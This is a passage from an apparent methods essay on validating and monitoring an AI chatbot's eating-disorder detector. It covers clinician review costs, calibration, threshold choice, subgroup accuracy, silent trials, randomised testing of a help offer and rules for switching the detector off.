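If two clinicians each spend five minutes on all 5,500 sampled conversations, the reading takes about 920 hours, or $92,000 at $100 an hour. Thousands of interviews would cost far more. A large AI company can afford this, but a small one may not be able to. A small company could share a study with others that use the same detector, as long as it also checked a sample of its own users' conversations. If it can't afford any check, it can still give everyone careful answers about food and a way to find help, without guessing who is ill.

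AI judges are much cheaper than clinicians, and some agree closely with them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement score of 0.81 between an AI judge and a clinician consensus on simulated chats about suicide. But the judge that Wang and colleagues used for eating disorders tended to be more lenient than a clinician. A judge and a detector that use similar models may also miss the same conversations. The operator could use a judge to choose extra conversations for clinicians to read, but it still needs a random sample that no AI has filtered.

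Reading real chats exposes private material to strangers, even if the operator removes names first. Users should have to opt in, and reviewers should work under medical confidentiality on a system that prevents copying. The study would expose 5,500 conversations, about half as many as a routine human review of all 10,000 flags would.

Volunteers may differ from other users, and this is hard to check. The operator could compare their flag rates, but that would mean running a health detector on people who had declined to take part. Comparing age ranges or conversation lengths would be less intrusive but also less informative. The operator should at least report how many people it invited and how many agreed, and avoid claiming that the results apply to all users.

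### Calibration and thresholds

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often users are ill. For example, about 30% of users with a score of 30% should have an eating disorder. The rule for acting on a flag depends on calibration because it checks whether the probability of illness reaches a minimum.

Detectors often fail this test because their developers train them on data in which illness is more common than it is among users. Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of ill and well people, and it gives someone a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of users are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this person are 9 to 99 and the probability of illness is about 8%. A chatbot that took the score literally would respond as if that probability were 90%.

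The operator can check calibration by grouping interviewed users by score. If 200 users scored about 30% and interviews show that 24 are ill, the true rate is 12% and scores in that range are two and a half times too high. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, wouldn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were divided by ten.

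After correcting the scores, the operator should fix the threshold before looking at the final test data. Under STARD-AI, researchers should report which thresholds they chose in advance. The Ash researchers raised theirs during the study, from one flag to three in four readings by the AI judge, because false positives were taking up too much of the clinicians' time. They reported the change and the reason, so readers can take it into account.

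Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores can make a detector look better than it is. With six true cases, a developer could set the threshold just below the lowest score and report a sensitivity of 100%. But if a seventh case came from the same population, any of the seven would be equally likely to have the lowest score. The new case therefore has about a one in seven chance of falling below the threshold, so the expected sensitivity on new cases is about 86%.

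### Groups and languages

A detector can perform well overall but poorly for men or for people who write in Hindi. Measuring the share of correct flags in each language takes fairly little work. With 125 flags per language, the operator could estimate a share of 20% to within about seven percentage points.

Comparing sensitivity takes far more reading. Five missed cases are too few to split among seven languages. Reading 5,000 unflagged conversations in each language would mean reading 35,000 in total, and the sensitivity estimate for any one language would still have a range as wide as 46% to 86%. The operator should decide in advance which groups matter most, recruit enough people from them and describe the other comparisons as exploratory.

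*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) checked a classifier of conversation topics against about 50 hand-labelled conversations from each of four countries. Its accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. With samples this small, the classifier may work equally well in both countries, or the true gap may be larger than ten points.

The operator can ask interview participants for their sex, age, ethnicity and weight. It shouldn't guess these from their chats, because that would add more uncertain inferences to the one the study is meant to test.

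### The silent trial

Next, the detector should run on live conversations without its flags triggering anything. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. It shows how the detector performs on current users before any response to its flags can change what they write.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants. When researchers ran it silently on new patients, its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. They found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the area under the curve recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

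A chatbot's users change too, so a trial that ran only in October would miss the diet questions people ask in January and any change in how people write about food during Ramadan. The operator should also have clinicians label fresh samples during the trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, but relatively few reported checking the model's output against what was clinically true. No formal guidelines exist for such trials, although the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project is developing some.

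The main ethical objection is that the operator would know of possible illness and do nothing. This is a serious concern if the detector is accurate and the offer of help works, but the operator doesn't yet know whether either is true. Flagged users would still get whatever the chatbot already provides. In Washington, the operator would have to keep its legally required referrals running and test the new detector alongside them.

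Reviewers may still read about someone who is fainting or in immediate danger. The operator should decide beforehand what reviewers will do in that case and explain it on the consent form. For example, a reviewer could have the chatbot send the user an urgent message about getting medical care. This wouldn't spoil the accuracy results, because the detector's decision would already be on record.

### Testing whether the offer helps

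Even an accurate flag doesn't help a user who ignores the offer. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running AI models inside medical record systems, argues that the final test of such a model is its effect on outcomes, not its accuracy. The operator should first make the offer to a small group of users, so that researchers can look for practical problems such as users misunderstanding it. DECIDE-AI is the relevant standard for this stage.

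The operator can then compare outcomes by having the chatbot make the offer to a random half of the participants the detector flags and respond as usual to the other half. The operator should randomise people rather than conversations, so that nobody gets the offer one day and not the next. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues describe CONSORT-AI, a standard for reporting such trials, in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. CONSORT-AI extends a general standard for randomised trials, which *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has since updated.

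A sensible main outcome is whether participants get a professional assessment within three months. The operator should also measure symptoms, though these may take longer to change. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, measured eating disorder symptoms, depression, anxiety and motivation for treatment in a randomised trial of an eating disorder chatbot. Their participants were already waiting for treatment, so the trial couldn't show whether an unexpected offer would prompt someone to seek it.

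The trial would have to be large because most flags are wrong. Suppose that 20% of flagged users are ill, and that the offer raises the share of ill users who get assessed from 10% to 15%. If 1% of well users get assessed either way, the assessment rate among all flagged users rises only from 2.8% to 3.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the operator would need about 5,000 people in each group to complete the trial. If only 10% of flags were correct, the operator would need about 13,000 in each group.

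Follow-up is another problem, since fewer than 1% of eligible people completed the follow-up surveys for the National Eating Disorders Association's online screen. Even at 1%, the operator would have to flag a million people to get 10,000 replies. The operator would instead have to recruit participants before the detector flags anyone, keep in touch with them and probably pay them.

The effects on well participants matter as much as the effects on ill ones, so the operator should ask well participants whether the offer upset them, made them anxious about food or led them to stop using the chatbot for health questions. Their answers, together with the benefit to ill participants, would give the first real estimates of the benefits and harms needed to apply the rule for acting on flags.

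If the operator couldn't randomise, it could compare people who scored just above the threshold with people who scored just below it. They should be similar apart from the offer, so a difference in outcomes would be evidence of its effect. But this comparison would provide little evidence about people with very high scores, who may have the most to gain.

### Monitoring and switching off

Validation results may no longer apply after an operator changes the chatbot's model, the detector's instructions or the threshold. Changing the instructions alone can change accuracy. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* reports a test on 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis helpline. With examples in its instructions, a model detected low suicide risk with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 92%. Without examples, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 49%.

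The operator should keep a set of labelled conversations and run it through every new version before release. Some results will change at random. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, an AI judge's outcome changed on 10% of conversations when researchers ran it again. Running the old version twice would show how much variation is normal. The operator should also replace some of the test conversations regularly, or developers may improve the detector only on those.

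Test conversations can't show how users have changed, so the operator also needs fresh samples of conversations. The flag rate gives the quickest warning because measuring it requires no labels. If a detector that normally flags 10,000 of a million conversations flags 13,000, the change is far too large to be chance. A new fasting trend or a faulty update may be responsible. A stable flag rate doesn't prove that the detector is still accurate, since false flags may be replacing correct ones.

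There is little published guidance on any of this. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, a third of which were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and only one guideline. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

The operator should set the conditions for switching off the detector before launch, when it has less reason to defend the product. At least 10% of flags must be correct to justify offering a questionnaire. Clinicians could label 200 random flags each month, and the operator could suspend the offer if fewer than 20 were correct. A suspension would almost never happen by chance if the true share were still 20%, and the operator would almost certainly notice a fall to 5% within a month. At exactly 10%, the rule would suspend the offer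 in nearly half of all months, which is reasonable for a detector that is barely worth using.

A monthly sample of flags can't show a fall in sensitivity, so the operator should review unflagged conversations again at least once a year and after any major change of model. Even this would reveal only a large fall. The operator should also suspend the offer in any language where fewer than 10% of flags are correct, and end it altogether if the randomised trial finds no benefit or finds that the harm to well users outweighs the benefit.

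If the operator switches off the detector, the chatbot should still answer questions about eating disorders carefully and offer the questionnaire to anyone who asks. The operator should also delete the stored flags, since a detector too inaccurate to use has probably left inaccurate records about people's health.
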